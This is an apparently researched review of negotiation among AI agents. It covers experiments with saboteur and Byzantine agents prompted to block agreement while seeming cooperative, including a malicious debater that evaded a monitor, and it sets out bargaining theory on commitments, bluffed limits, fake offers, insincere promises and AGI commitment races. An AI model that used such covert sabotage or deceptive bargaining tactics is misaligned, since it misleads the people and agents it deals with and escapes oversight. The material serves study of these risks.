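With GPT-4o mini, agreement became more common when a saboteur was present, and with Qwen2.5-72B it did not change. The rise from 55 to 90 percent exceeds its margin of error of about 25 points, but it is one of a dozen comparisons, and a difference this large could easily appear in one of them by chance. The rise from 55 to 70 percent is well within the margin.

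There may also be a real effect. The two newer models also agreed more often when the environmental group was greedy. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a single stubborn party might lead the others to concede earlier or form a broader coalition, though they did not test this. The same could happen with a saboteur.

The scoring method is another possible explanation. In one of the 20 GPT-4o mini games with a targeted saboteur, the final deal counted as satisfying all six parties. That should be impossible if the saboteur's threshold is above 100, so the evaluation apparently used the environmental group's ordinary threshold. A deal could then pass while leaving some other party dissatisfied, as in the compromising variant. If so, the new figures avoid the mismatch in the original comparison, but they don't measure the same thing as the original adversarial figures.

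Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found faults in the original evaluation code. It lowered the proposer's threshold by 10 points in every game, although the prompts promised the proposer a 10-point bonus only if all parties agreed. If the proposer's last message contained no readable deal, the code used the proposer's most recent readable deal instead. Both faults can inflate success rates. The code also accepted deals that equalled a threshold, while the original paper required deals to exceed it. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues do not think the faults invalidate the original results. A fault that raises all rates by similar amounts would not change the differences between variants much, but nobody has published the original GPT-4 rates with the faults corrected.

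They conclude that agents with greedy or adversarial prompts do make outcomes worse for the group, as originally claimed. Their evidence for the adversarial case is mainly that the targeted party, a labour union, scored lower. The agreement rates in their table do not show that a saboteur prevents deals. A greedy proposer, by contrast, lowered the rate for all three models, although the 10-point drop for GPT-4o mini could be due to chance. In this game, having the power to veto a deal and propose the final package seems to have mattered more than wanting the talks to fail.

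### Malicious members in consensus games

Several experiments from 2026 use a simpler task: a group only has to agree on a number. The honest agents don't care which number it is, so conflicting interests can't explain a failure. Computer scientists call the malicious members *Byzantine*, a term for parts of a system that may behave in any way.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents propose whole numbers from 0 to 50, explain their proposals to each other, and vote on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement was valid only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. Eight honest agents, all running on the open model Qwen3-14B, played with one to four malicious agents prompted to keep them from agreeing while appearing cooperative.

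The number of votes needed to stop depends on how many malicious agents join the eight honest ones. With one malicious agent, six of the nine votes are enough, so two honest agents can hesitate without preventing a stop. With three or four malicious agents, eight votes are needed, so if they keep voting to continue, all eight honest agents must vote to stop.

Valid agreements became rarer when malicious agents were present, mostly because games ran out of time before the agents agreed. The honest agents seldom settled on an invalid result. These findings come from 25 runs per setting with one kind of malicious prompt, and more skilful saboteurs might act differently.

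Even without malicious agents, only 41.6 percent of 600 games ended in valid agreement. The games used two models and groups of four, eight and sixteen agents. The rate was 67.4 percent for the larger model and 15.8 percent for the smaller one. A failed negotiation between language models is therefore weak evidence of sabotage unless the same models usually reach agreement when every agent is honest.

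Berdoz and colleagues also found that a warning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present can make valid agreement less likely, even when every agent is honest. The larger model's rate of valid agreement was 75.4 percent without the warning and 59.1 percent with it. Agents in a real negotiation might react similarly to a warning about spoilers, but this experiment can't settle that, since its agents had nothing to lose from a bad agreement.

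Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared such groups with a classical theorem. If *B* of *N* fully connected agents are malicious, a method that guarantees agreement among the honest ones exists if and only if *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1. With 15 honest agents, the condition holds for up to seven malicious ones. But the theorem only establishes that such a method exists, and a language model following a prompt may not be using it.

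In their experiment, 15 honest agents running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B often failed to agree, even well within that limit. In one set of ten runs per setting, they agreed in 70 percent of runs with no malicious agents, 10 percent with two and 30 percent with four. The rise from two to four shows how noisy ten runs can be, since four malicious agents should not be easier to handle than two. Here too, failure meant no agreement. Anand and Pappas use "invalid consensus" to mean only that the honest agents still held different numbers at the end.

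A simple filter brought agreement close to 100 percent. It removed the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before each honest agent chose its next number. It also worked when the researchers set it to expect six malicious agents and there were only four, two or none. However, the test favoured the filter, because the malicious agents did not know about it and had instructions to push toward the top or bottom of the range, where it removes proposals. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur could evade the filter by naming numbers inside the honest range. The filter also has no obvious equivalent in a negotiation over packages, where there is no natural highest or lowest proposal.

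Whether a malicious member prevents a decision or causes a bad one depends partly on how the group decides. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious agent, trained to disrupt the group, among three honest ones in two different games. In the first, the honest agents had ten rounds to settle on the same number, and the malicious agent lowered their success rate from 46 to 14 percent. Success depended only on the honest agents' final choices, so the malicious agent could affect it only through its messages and stated positions.

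In the second game, the group debated exam questions and adopted the majority answer from the honest agents' final responses. Accuracy fell from 69 to 25 percent. Groups in this game usually fail by making a wrong decision, because a majority vote generally produces an answer even when members disagree. A second language model monitoring the debates flagged the malicious agent in only 13 percent of them. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack removed most of its effect.

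The malicious debater wanted the group to choose a particular wrong answer, so it was not a spoiler in the strict sense. A rule that always produces a decision gives a spoiler little to block but doesn't protect the group from a member that wants a bad decision. The five-party negotiations of Sarker and colleagues are closer to the number game, because the spoiler only has to keep the others from agreeing before time runs out.

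## Binding commitments and how they produce deadlock

Talks can also run out of time even when every party wants a deal. For example, two deal-seekers may each bind themselves to a demand, find the demands incompatible, and be unable to back down. A *commitment* is a step that prevents a party from retreating from a stated position, or leaves it worse off if it does. Why anyone would make one is not obvious, since it only removes options.

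### Why a party might give up its freedom to concede

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the standard explanation of how a binding commitment helps a negotiator. When many prices would suit both parties, each would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so neither has a good reason to stop at any particular price. But if one party can no longer concede, the other has to accept its terms or go without a deal.

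Schelling's example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer could announce that it will pay at most $16,000, but a seller who knows the true figure has no reason to believe this. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that it won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if it does. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, so the buyer would rather walk away. The buyer's claim is now true, and a seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all should accept.

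The seller has to know about the bet and understand it. Otherwise, the buyer has given up its flexibility for nothing.

The bet must also be hard to undo. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would accept, because the bet pays nothing at that price. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that it costs too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

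Finally, the buyer must commit first. If the seller has already bound itself to $19,000, the buyer's bet only prevents a sale. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter and are bound as soon as they sign. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible terms. A party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other can't deter it by committing first.

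Few real commitments are as firm as the bet. Union leaders may stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted less than the union demanded. A government may negotiate under a law that it can't change in time. A principal can also send an agent with instructions the agent can't change, which makes the agent's position firm if the other side can see the instructions. The AI agents in the experiments described earlier had fixed instructions, but these were confidential, so they couldn't serve as commitments in Schelling's sense.

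### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

A commitment to a price is unconditional, whereas threats, promises and warnings are about what a party will do if the other party does something. The table uses invented statements by a ministry negotiating over a building project.

| Kind | Statement by the ministry | Would it want to do this when the time comes? |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "The law caps our share at $10 million, and parliament is in recess." | It might prefer to pay more, but it can't |
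| Threat | "If you choose the riverside site, we will cancel the whole project." | No, because it would lose a project it values |
| Warning | "If you choose the riverside site, we will leave, because flood repairs would cost us more than we gain." | Yes |
| Promise | "If you start work now, we will pay the second half next year." | No, because by then it would rather keep the money |

A warning only tells the other party about an incentive that already exists. Schelling calls this a threat too, but distinguishes it from a threat to do something that would hurt both sides. The second kind needs a commitment behind it, because the party would not want to carry it out once it had failed to deter the other. At that point, both sides would like to undo the threat.

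A promise needs a commitment because the party making it will have a reason to cheat later. The party receiving a promise can release the other from it, but a commitment to a price is useless if the other party can cancel it. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go in return for silence. The prisoner would gladly agree but has no way to guarantee that silence. Companies can make more credible promises because others can sue them, which makes people willing to lend them money.

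Breaking a threat or promise into small steps can make it more believable. A donor that threatens to end all aid over a small misuse of funds may not seem serious, but it can cut the aid a little after each misuse. Two parties that each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does can pay in small instalments, so neither risks more than one instalment.

A party can make any of these statements without having bound itself to anything. The next section discusses such pretended commitments.

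### A game in which both parties try to bind themselves

Suppose two parties have 100 to divide, and each may try to bind itself to a demand of 80. They decide simultaneously whether to try. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one party is bound, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If neither is bound, they split the money equally. If both are bound, they get nothing.

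When both try, they lose the money with probability *q*². Otherwise they share the full 100, and because their positions are identical, each expects half of it:

50(1 − *q*²).

If only one party tries, it expects 80*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 + 30*q*. The other expects 50 − 30*q*. If neither tries, each gets 50. With *q* = 0.5, one party's expected payoffs are:

| | The other party tries | The other party does not try |
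|---|---|---|
| It tries | 37.5 | 65 |
| It does not try | 35 | 50 |

Trying is better in both columns, so two rational parties will both try. Each then expects 37.5 instead of the 50 it would get if neither tried, and a quarter of negotiations fail. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off.

The result changes when commitments are more reliable. Trying is the better reply to an attempt only if

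50(1 − *q*²) > 50 − 30*q*,

which simplifies to *q* < 0.6.

| *q* | Both try: each expects | Only the other tries: it expects | Chance of deadlock if both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48 | 44 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 35 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 32 | 32 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 26 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Above 0.6, a party that expects the other to try should hold back and accept the smaller share. The game is then like Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both know which of them will hold back, they never deadlock, though the split is likely to be unequal.

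If they don't know, the symmetric equilibrium is for each party to try to commit with probability 0.6/*q*. In an *equilibrium*, neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. Each party then ends up bound with probability 0.6, so the chance of deadlock stays at 0.6², or 36 percent, however reliable commitments become. Each party's expected payoff is 32.

The cutoff of 0.6 depends on the size of the demand. For a demand of *D*, trying is the better reply to an attempt when *q* < (*D* − 50)/50, so the cutoff is 0.2 for a demand of 60 and 1 for a demand of 100. Larger demands make deadlock more likely because a party that holds back gets less.

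### The models of Crawford and of Ellingsen and Miettinen

Economists have studied versions of this game in which the parties also choose their demands. Vincent Crawford published the first formal model in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) explains that the two parties in Crawford's model make their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns its own potential loss, but not the other's, and decides whether to stick to its demand. Crawford found that there are usually equilibria without deadlock when large losses from backing down are likely, but that every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock when such losses are unlikely enough.

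It may seem odd that deadlock is harder to avoid when commitments are weak. Suppose each party has a one-in-four chance of a cost so high that it can't back down, and otherwise backs down for free. Both were going to ask for 50, but one asks for 60 instead. There are four possible outcomes:

- Only the party asking for 60 is bound (probability 3/16), so it gets 60.
- Only the other party is bound (3/16), so it gets the 50 the other offered.
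- Neither is bound (9/16), so both back down and share the disputed 10, which gives it 55.
- Both are bound (1/16), so it gets nothing.

Asking for more than an equal share has an average payoff of about 51.6, slightly more than the 50 from asking for an equal share, because the chance that both parties are bound is small. In a version of the model with only two cost levels, Dutta shows that every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock if the chance of a high cost is below one half. For any chance *q* between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which both parties ask for more than half and deadlock with probability *q*².

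Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a more pessimistic result. In their model, making a commitment has a small cost, and chance alone decides whether it holds, as in the 80/20 game. If there is any possibility of failure, both parties try to commit to taking everything, and they deadlock with probability *q*², where *q* is the probability that a commitment holds. At *q* = 0.9, they would lose the deal 81 percent of the time. If commitments always hold, there are three possible outcomes: the first party takes everything, the second party takes everything, or there is a high probability of conflict.

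Making commitments more reliable can therefore allow an equilibrium without deadlock in Crawford's model, but in Ellingsen and Miettinen's it makes deadlock more frequent until commitments become certain.

The difference comes from what happens when an attempt fails. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the party then has to back down, but in Crawford's it can choose. In an earlier draft of *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011), Dutta objects that it is unclear why a party should have to back down regardless of what the other party does. The 80/20 game has the same problem. At *q* = 0.5, a party whose attempt has failed gets 20 or 50 with equal chance, an average of 35. If it could refuse to back down, and the other party still conceded whenever its own attempt failed, it would get 80 or nothing with equal chance, an average of 40, so it would rather refuse.

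Letting parties choose also gives them a reason to moderate their demands, since a generous offer makes the other party more willing to concede. In Dutta's own model, both parties learn both costs almost exactly before they decide, and costs can take intermediate values. The parties never deadlock if they face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be at least as high as they would be if every value in the range were equally likely.

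Which model fits a software agent depends on how the agent is bound. Ellingsen and Miettinen's fits an agent with fixed instructions that its principal might not manage to change before the deadline. Crawford's is closer to an agent that can abandon its stated position, but only at some loss, such as damage to its principal's reputation.

Deadlock may also be temporary. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Tough negotiations* (2014), commitments lapse at random times. The parties begin with incompatible demands and agree once one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse faster. However, a negotiation limited to fifteen rounds might end before either commitment lapses.

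These models all involve two parties. With more parties, the risk depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that inefficient equilibria always exist under unanimity but never under majority or supermajority rules.

### Deadlock without a spoiler

In all these models, both parties prefer many possible deals to no agreement, so a party that never concedes is not necessarily a spoiler.

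Suppose one negotiation in ten involves a spoiler that always prevents a deal. The other nine are between deal-seekers in the 80/20 game with *q* = 0.5, where commitments cause a quarter of negotiations to fail. Spoilers then cause 10 percent of all negotiations to fail, and deal-seekers' commitments cause another 22.5 percent to fail. An observer who blamed a spoiler for every failure would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

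Commitments also complicate the definition of a spoiler. After the bet, the house buyer would rather have no deal than pay more than $16,000. If the seller had bound itself to accept no less than $19,000, each party would prefer no deal to any price the other would accept, and the formula given earlier would class both as spoilers. A more sensible definition would exclude penalties that parties impose on themselves to get better terms, and would class the buyer and seller as deadlocked deal-seekers.

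Two deal-seekers in this position both gain if they can undo their commitments. Schelling suggests giving the other party an excuse to concede, such as a new reading of its original demand that lets it accept less without losing face. A spoiler has no use for such an excuse, so a party's response to one may be better evidence of whether it wants a deal than its firmness was. But deal-seekers can disagree about how to undo a deadlock, since each way out favours one of them, so a party that rejects one way out isn't necessarily a spoiler.

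People deadlock even without a way to bind themselves. Crawford's lecture slides, *Behavioural Economics* (2013), describe experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs had to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. Each ticket gave its holder a one percent chance of winning their own prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. Both got nothing if they failed to agree, yet between 8 and 33 percent of pairs failed, depending on the conditions.

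They failed most often when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when it was unclear what the other knew. Dividing the tickets equally gives each person 50, while dividing the expected money equally gives 80 tickets to the person with the $5 prize and 20 to the other, for an expected $4 each. Each person could sincerely hold out for the standard that favoured them. Schelling had noted that firm positions usually rest on a principle, because a party can hardly explain why it would give up a deal over one arbitrary number rather than a nearby one.

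*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports more encouraging results from an experiment in which pairs divided 12 euros. One player proposed a split, and the other, the responder, had a minimum it would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first irrevocably commit to its minimum and show it to the proposer. A purely selfish responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would get only 2 without a deal, but most responders committed to about half or slightly more.

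When both players could commit simultaneously, both tended to choose an even split, and by the late rounds they lost almost no money. Players lost more in a version without visible commitments, because responders often rejected low offers. Chlaß and Miettinen think the best explanations are reciprocity and a concern that both players have equal opportunities. The game also had an obvious fair split, which many negotiations over packages lack. The experiment shows that the ability to commit does not always lead to the aggressive demands in the models. AI agents would avoid deadlock for the same reason only if they made similarly moderate demands.

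### Would software agents race to commit first?

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems might have strong reasons to bind themselves as early as possible, before they understand the consequences. The argument is theoretical and mainly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Kokotajlo describes the post's claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", but later added a note calling the problem one of the most important to think about.

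Some agents choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Even when another party has deliberately put them in a bad situation, they pick the best option left. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards because they give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse for them, and bullies because they make threats when they expect them to work.

The people in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment did not fit this description. Language models learn from human writing and might pick up similar habits, but a principal can tell its agent to care only about the result, and training that rewards an agent's own score might have the same effect. The description is therefore plausible for some agents, though not true of software in general.

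The argument also assumes that agents can bind themselves and that others can tell. Kokotajlo thinks both would be much easier for AGI than for people, because it could alter its own code. But none of the agents in the negotiation experiments covered earlier can confirm that another is bound. Even a verified program would be weak evidence of a binding commitment if the agent's principal could replace it. A later section discusses methods of verification.

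If agents can make verifiable commitments, going first is an advantage. In the 80/20 game with *q* = 1, a party that commits before the other gets 80, and the other does best to accept 20. Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean the order in which agents learn about each other, which need not match clock time. An agent that could predict another's commitment by reasoning about the other's program would be in the same position as one that had received a message announcing it. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought much about the others, because what they learn might lead them to submit.

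So far, the race produces an unequal deal but no deadlock. Deadlock requires each agent to commit without knowing about the other's commitment. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs separately resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different standards for what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over their no-deal payoffs. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

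These standards can conflict. Suppose A and B divide 100, but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the total in proportion to the most each could gain, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to 67 and B to 50, their demands exceed the total by 17, and they can't make a deal even though both standards are reasonable.

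One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the deadlock and avoid it. The 80/20 game partly supports this, because above *q* = 0.6 an agent that expects the other to commit does better to hold back. Schelling noted that the risk of simultaneous commitment deters parties from committing. However, if neither agent can tell whether the other will hold back, the symmetric equilibrium still ends in deadlock 36 percent of the time. Kokotajlo replies to the objection that the pressure to commit early makes agents decide when they are less informed than they could be. This reply is strongest for agents that can bind themselves permanently long before they meet, since agents that can wait and read each other's proposals are under less pressure.

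Negotiations can fail without either agent making a mistake. At *q* = 0.5, trying to commit is each party's best choice whatever the other does, and a quarter of negotiations still fail. Another objection therefore looks weak, namely that an AGI foolish enough to fall for this argument would fall for many others like it, and so be too incompetent to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it.

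Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, but Kokotajlo thinks AGI might differ because it could make more devastating commitments, be harder to retaliate against, and care less about its reputation. Reputation seems likely to matter a good deal for commercial agents, since they may act for the same companies repeatedly, and Kokotajlo accepts that it prevents most bullying when the stakes are ordinary. But reputation can also make deadlock more likely. Schelling observed that a party with many other negotiations can credibly refuse to concede in one, because a concession would weaken its position in the rest. A retailer whose agents deal with thousands of suppliers is in this situation.

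*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally proposed a general solution in which an agent avoids another's influence by not simulating it until it has made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the method might keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. That would help in a case like the demands for 67 and 50 above, where most of the money is not in dispute.

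## Pretending to be committed, and escalation

A party that makes a real commitment, such as Schelling's bet, puts something at risk, and if both parties make one, they may lose the deal. It is easier for an agent to pretend, since it can write that its instructions forbid a lower price whatever those instructions are.

Such a claim is a *deceptive commitment*, a term that also covers a promise the agent doesn't intend to keep. Deal-seekers and spoilers can both use deceptive commitments, but they tend to tell different lies because they want different results.

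### False limits, false offers and empty promises

The simplest lie is for a party to say that it cannot concede. Schelling's house buyer could falsely claim to have bet $5,000 that it won't pay more than $16,000. A seller who believes this should accept $16,000, just as with a real bet. If the seller refuses, the buyer can still raise its offer without losing $5,000. But a seller who suspects that the bet is fake has a reason to wait for a higher offer.

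A party can also lie about its acceptance threshold or about an offer from someone else. Such a lie misrepresents what a deal is worth to the party, rather than whether it can change its offer. Suppose the coffee seller, who needs at least $4, thinks the buyer is equally likely to value the bean at $6 or $8. If the seller asks for $5.50, it always makes a sale and gains $1.50. If it invents a rival offer of $7 and insists on $7.50, it sells only if the buyer values the bean at $8. The seller loses half the sales but gains $3.50 on the rest, so the lie raises its average gain to $1.75.

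The remaining form is the insincere promise. A company might promise to support the residents' compensation claim next round if they accept the riverside site now, while planning not to support it.

| Form | Use to a deal-seeker | Use to a spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| False claim that it cannot concede | It names a position the others can just about accept, so that they give way | It names a position they can't accept, so that its refusals look involuntary |
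| False threshold or outside offer | It overstates its minimum but stays within the range of feasible deals | It overstates its minimum until no feasible deal seems to exist |
| Insincere promise | It gets a concession now and breaks its word after the deal | It keeps the others working on packages it will refuse |

Agents that want a deal are the main users of false limits and thresholds, usually to get a larger share. These claims also work for a spoiler in a two-party sale, where a seller can make a buyer with an $8 limit leave just by convincingly claiming to have a $9 offer. When a deal needs four of five votes, they can backfire, because the others may stop seeking the spoiler's vote, just as if it had admitted its aim. The spoiler then does better to claim a threshold that the others always seem close to meeting.

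Deal-seekers and spoilers are tempted to break their promises at different times. A deal-seeker that promises to vote yes in return for a better site normally has good reason to keep its promise once it gets the site, because it now likes the package. It is tempted to cheat later, when the deal is signed and its own obligations fall due. A spoiler is tempted before the vote, because promising to support the next version gains it another round, and it can then object to that version too.

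In July 1914, the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference to mediate between Austria and Serbia. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that Bethmann Hollweg did this because openness would have made Germany look like the aggressor, weakening support for his policies at home and hardening British opinion. Because of the pretence, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

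### Obstinate types and their imitators

A false claim to be committed works only if the other party thinks it might be true. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models bargaining on this basis. Two parties divide 100, and each may be an *obstinate type*, which always demands the same share, accepts any offer that gives it at least that much and rejects anything less. Otherwise it is flexible, and would take a smaller share rather than lose the deal. Each party knows its own type, but knows only how likely the other is to be obstinate.

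The negotiation then goes as follows.

1. Each party announces a demand. A flexible party imitates an obstinate type by announcing a demand that such a type would make.
2. If the demands add up to 100 or less, the parties have a deal.
3. If they add up to more, each party decides from moment to moment whether to hold out or to accept the other's demand.
4. The talks end when one party concedes. If both are obstinate, they never end.

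A flexible party could offer a compromise instead, but doing so would reveal that it is flexible. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes on the model, points out that a party that has revealed its flexibility concedes at once if the other has not, because the other now expects to win and has no reason to concede. In effect, each flexible party can only keep pretending to be committed or give in completely. Economists call this a war of attrition.

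### How fast each side concedes

Suppose A and B each demand 70 out of 100. The one that concedes gets 30. Each round of delay reduces what each of them ends up with by 10 percent.

Consider a flexible A deciding whether to concede now or wait a little. Waiting postpones the 30 it could have, which costs it 3 per round. If B concedes in the meantime, A gets 70 instead of 30, a gain of 40. Write *λ* for the rate at which B concedes. A is indifferent between conceding and waiting when the cost equals the expected gain:

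3 = 40*λ*, so *λ* = 0.075.

B must therefore concede at a rate of 7.5 percent per round. If it conceded faster than this, A would rather wait than concede, and if it conceded more slowly, A would give up at once. With *α* for the share of the total that each party demands and *r*ᴬ for A's cost of delay, the general formula is

*λ*ᴮ = *r*ᴬ(1 − *α*ᴮ) / (*α*ᴬ + *α*ᴮ − 1).

B's rate depends on how much A loses from delay, not on how much B loses, because it has to keep A in doubt. A's rate must likewise keep B in doubt, and since their demands and losses from delay are equal here, A also concedes at 7.5 percent per round.

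### Who gives way first

Suppose now that A has a 10 percent chance of being obstinate and B a 5 percent chance. Only flexible parties concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. At 7.5 percent per round, this probability grows by a factor of e^(0.075*t) over *t* rounds. For A it would reach 100 percent after about 31 rounds, and for B after about 40.

These times can't differ in equilibrium. If everyone knew by round 31 that A was obstinate while B might still be flexible, a flexible B would give in at that moment. A flexible A would expect this and stop conceding shortly before round 31 to collect the prize, so A would not be conceding at the required rate.

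B, as the less credible party, has to close the gap at the start. It concedes immediately with some probability *x*. If it doesn't, the probability that it is obstinate jumps from 5 percent to 0.05/(1 − *x*), and this has to match A's 10 percent:

0.05 / (1 − *x*) = 0.10, so *x* = ½.

B concedes at once half the time overall. Because an obstinate B never concedes, a flexible B must do so at once in about 53 percent of cases. A flexible A expects 50 on average, since it has an even chance of getting 70 or entering a contest worth 30 to it. A flexible B expects only 30, which it could have had by accepting A's demand immediately. A difference of five percentage points in credibility is worth 20 points to A.

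The table shows what happens next.

| Rounds of holding out | Probability that each remaining party is obstinate | Chance that the talks are still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (B has not conceded at once) | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 21% | 11% |
| 20 | 45% | 2.5% |
| 31 | 100% | 0.5% |

The final half a percent is the chance that both parties really are obstinate. Most of the loss in this model comes from deals that are reached late.

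B could do better by asking for less. If it demands 60, and is as likely to be obstinate about 60 as it was about 70, conceding now gives A 40, so A loses more by waiting and has less to gain from it. To keep A undecided between conceding and waiting, B must concede at 13.3 percent per round, while A needs to concede at only 10 percent. Because B's rate is higher, its failure to concede becomes convincing sooner, after about 22 rounds compared with 23 for A. This makes A slightly the weaker party, and it concedes at once about 5 percent of the time. B expects 31.6, a little more than when it demanded 70. False claims to be bound therefore work better for modest demands than for large ones, at least when both are equally believable.

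Abreu and Gul also show that even a tiny chance that a party is obstinate can shape the outcome, because the longer the party holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate. As the initial chance shrinks toward zero on both sides, with a wide range of obstinate types to imitate, the delay disappears and the more patient party gets the larger share. Two equally patient parties split the money evenly.

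People seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested it in a laboratory experiment with obstinate types planted among the players. The other players imitated them, and the data fitted the theory qualitatively. It is an open question whether AI agents would do the same. The model assumes that both parties share correct estimates of how likely each is to be obstinate, and it is hard to see where two newly deployed agents would get figures like 10 and 5 percent.

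### Why a spoiler is not an obstinate type

Neither a spoiler nor an extremely obstinate party ever concedes, but the obstinate party wants a deal on its own terms, while the spoiler wants no deal. If A offers B the 70 it has demanded, an obstinate B accepts, but a spoiler has to refuse, raise its demand, or find a new objection. To avoid this, a spoiler can demand something that A will never offer.

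The indifference condition fails too. A flexible party accepts a loss from each round of delay in the hope that the other will give in. A spoiler loses nothing from delay if it gains from the failure of the talks, and it would regard the other's concession as a setback. So no rate of concession by the other party would make it indifferent between holding out and conceding.

Watching a party hold out therefore doesn't show whether it is obstinate or a spoiler. If B was equally likely to be either at the start, then after 30 rounds of refusals A can be nearly sure that B is one of them, but the two are still equally likely.

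The possibility of a spoiler also slows down negotiations between deal-seekers. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B is a spoiler and would reject even a full concession, leaving A with nothing. Conceding is then worth 20 to A on average instead of 30, so A loses 2 instead of 3 by waiting a round. If B concedes first, A still gets 40 more than it would have by conceding, because a B that concedes can't be a spoiler and would have accepted A's concession. A will now hold out even if B's chance of conceding is only 5 percent per round. Two flexible agents will therefore take longer to settle, even though neither is a spoiler. Something similar may have happened in the number games described earlier, where a warning about malicious agents reduced agreement in groups that had none, though those agents were not bargaining over shares.

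### Why costly conflicts happen at all

In Abreu and Gul's model the parties lose time, but in other disputes they damage each other, and the damage may grow with each move. Fearon, a political scientist, starts from the fact that even wars are puzzling, because both sides lose something by fighting and so there should be a settlement that both prefer.

In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each. Because fighting is costly, there is a range of deals that both prefer to war, in which each gets more than $30.

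Fearon allows one exception, for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose, with his numbers, that one party gets a benefit worth *b* from the conflict instead of paying $20 to fight. War is then worth $50 + *b* to it, while the other party would concede at most $70. It prefers war to every deal the other party would accept, and so becomes a spoiler, only if *b* exceeds $20, which is what war costs the other party. If *b* is less than $20, both parties still prefer some deal to war.

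For everyone else, the question is what keeps them from finding the deal. Fearon thinks there are two good answers.

The first is private information that the parties have reasons to misrepresent. Suppose A can make one final demand and doesn't know whether war would cost B $20 or only $5. A high-cost B accepts any demand that leaves it at least $30, while a low-cost B needs at least $45. If A demands $55, either type accepts. If A demands $70, a high-cost B accepts but a low-cost B fights, which leaves A with $30. If A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B's costs are high, demanding $70 yields $60 on average, compared with a certain $55. A rational A therefore demands $70 and runs a one-in-four risk of war.

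Asking B about its costs would not help, because a high-cost B gains $15 if A mistakes it for a low-cost B. B's answer would be cheap talk, and even a true claim of low costs would sound like a bluff. On 21 July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning made little impression on German leaders, who had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate.

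Sometimes a party can't tell the truth without weakening its own position. Before the war of 1904, Russia was almost certain that it could defeat Japan. Japan's army chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance, provided that it attacked immediately. Japan knew more than Russia did about both armies, and sharing that knowledge might have persuaded Russia to compromise. But Russia would have had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI agent faces the same choice if it has to reveal its principal's plans to prove that the principal's alternatives are good.

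### When the parties cannot trust the future

Fearon's other answer is that the parties may know everything about each other and still be unable to commit to how they will act later. Imagine that A and B divide $100 in each of three years, and that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 90 percent after the first year. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting costs each side $20.

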